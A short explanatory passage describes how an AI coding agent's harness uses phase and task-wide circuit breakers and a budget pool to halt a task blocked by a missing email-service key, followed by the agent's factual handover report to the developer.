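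In the second round of testing, the agent asks to return to planning and switch to another email service. The testing counter is at two of four, so the phase breaker wouldn't trip. But the task has already used both of its plans, so the task-wide breaker halts the task. Another cycle of the same size would have emptied the pool and the testing reserve, and the new service would probably have needed a key too.

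The developer receives this handover:

```
State      blocked
Tests      11 of 12 pass
Error      access key for the email service is missing
Plans      2 of 2 used
Returns    1 completed; a second refused
Spent      $42 of $60
Outside    no emails sent; live database unchanged
Needs      a test key for the email service
Resume     at testing, with the same counters
```

When the developer adds the key, the harness can rerun the email test without another plan. If all 12 tests pass on that run, the feature will have cost $44 before deployment.
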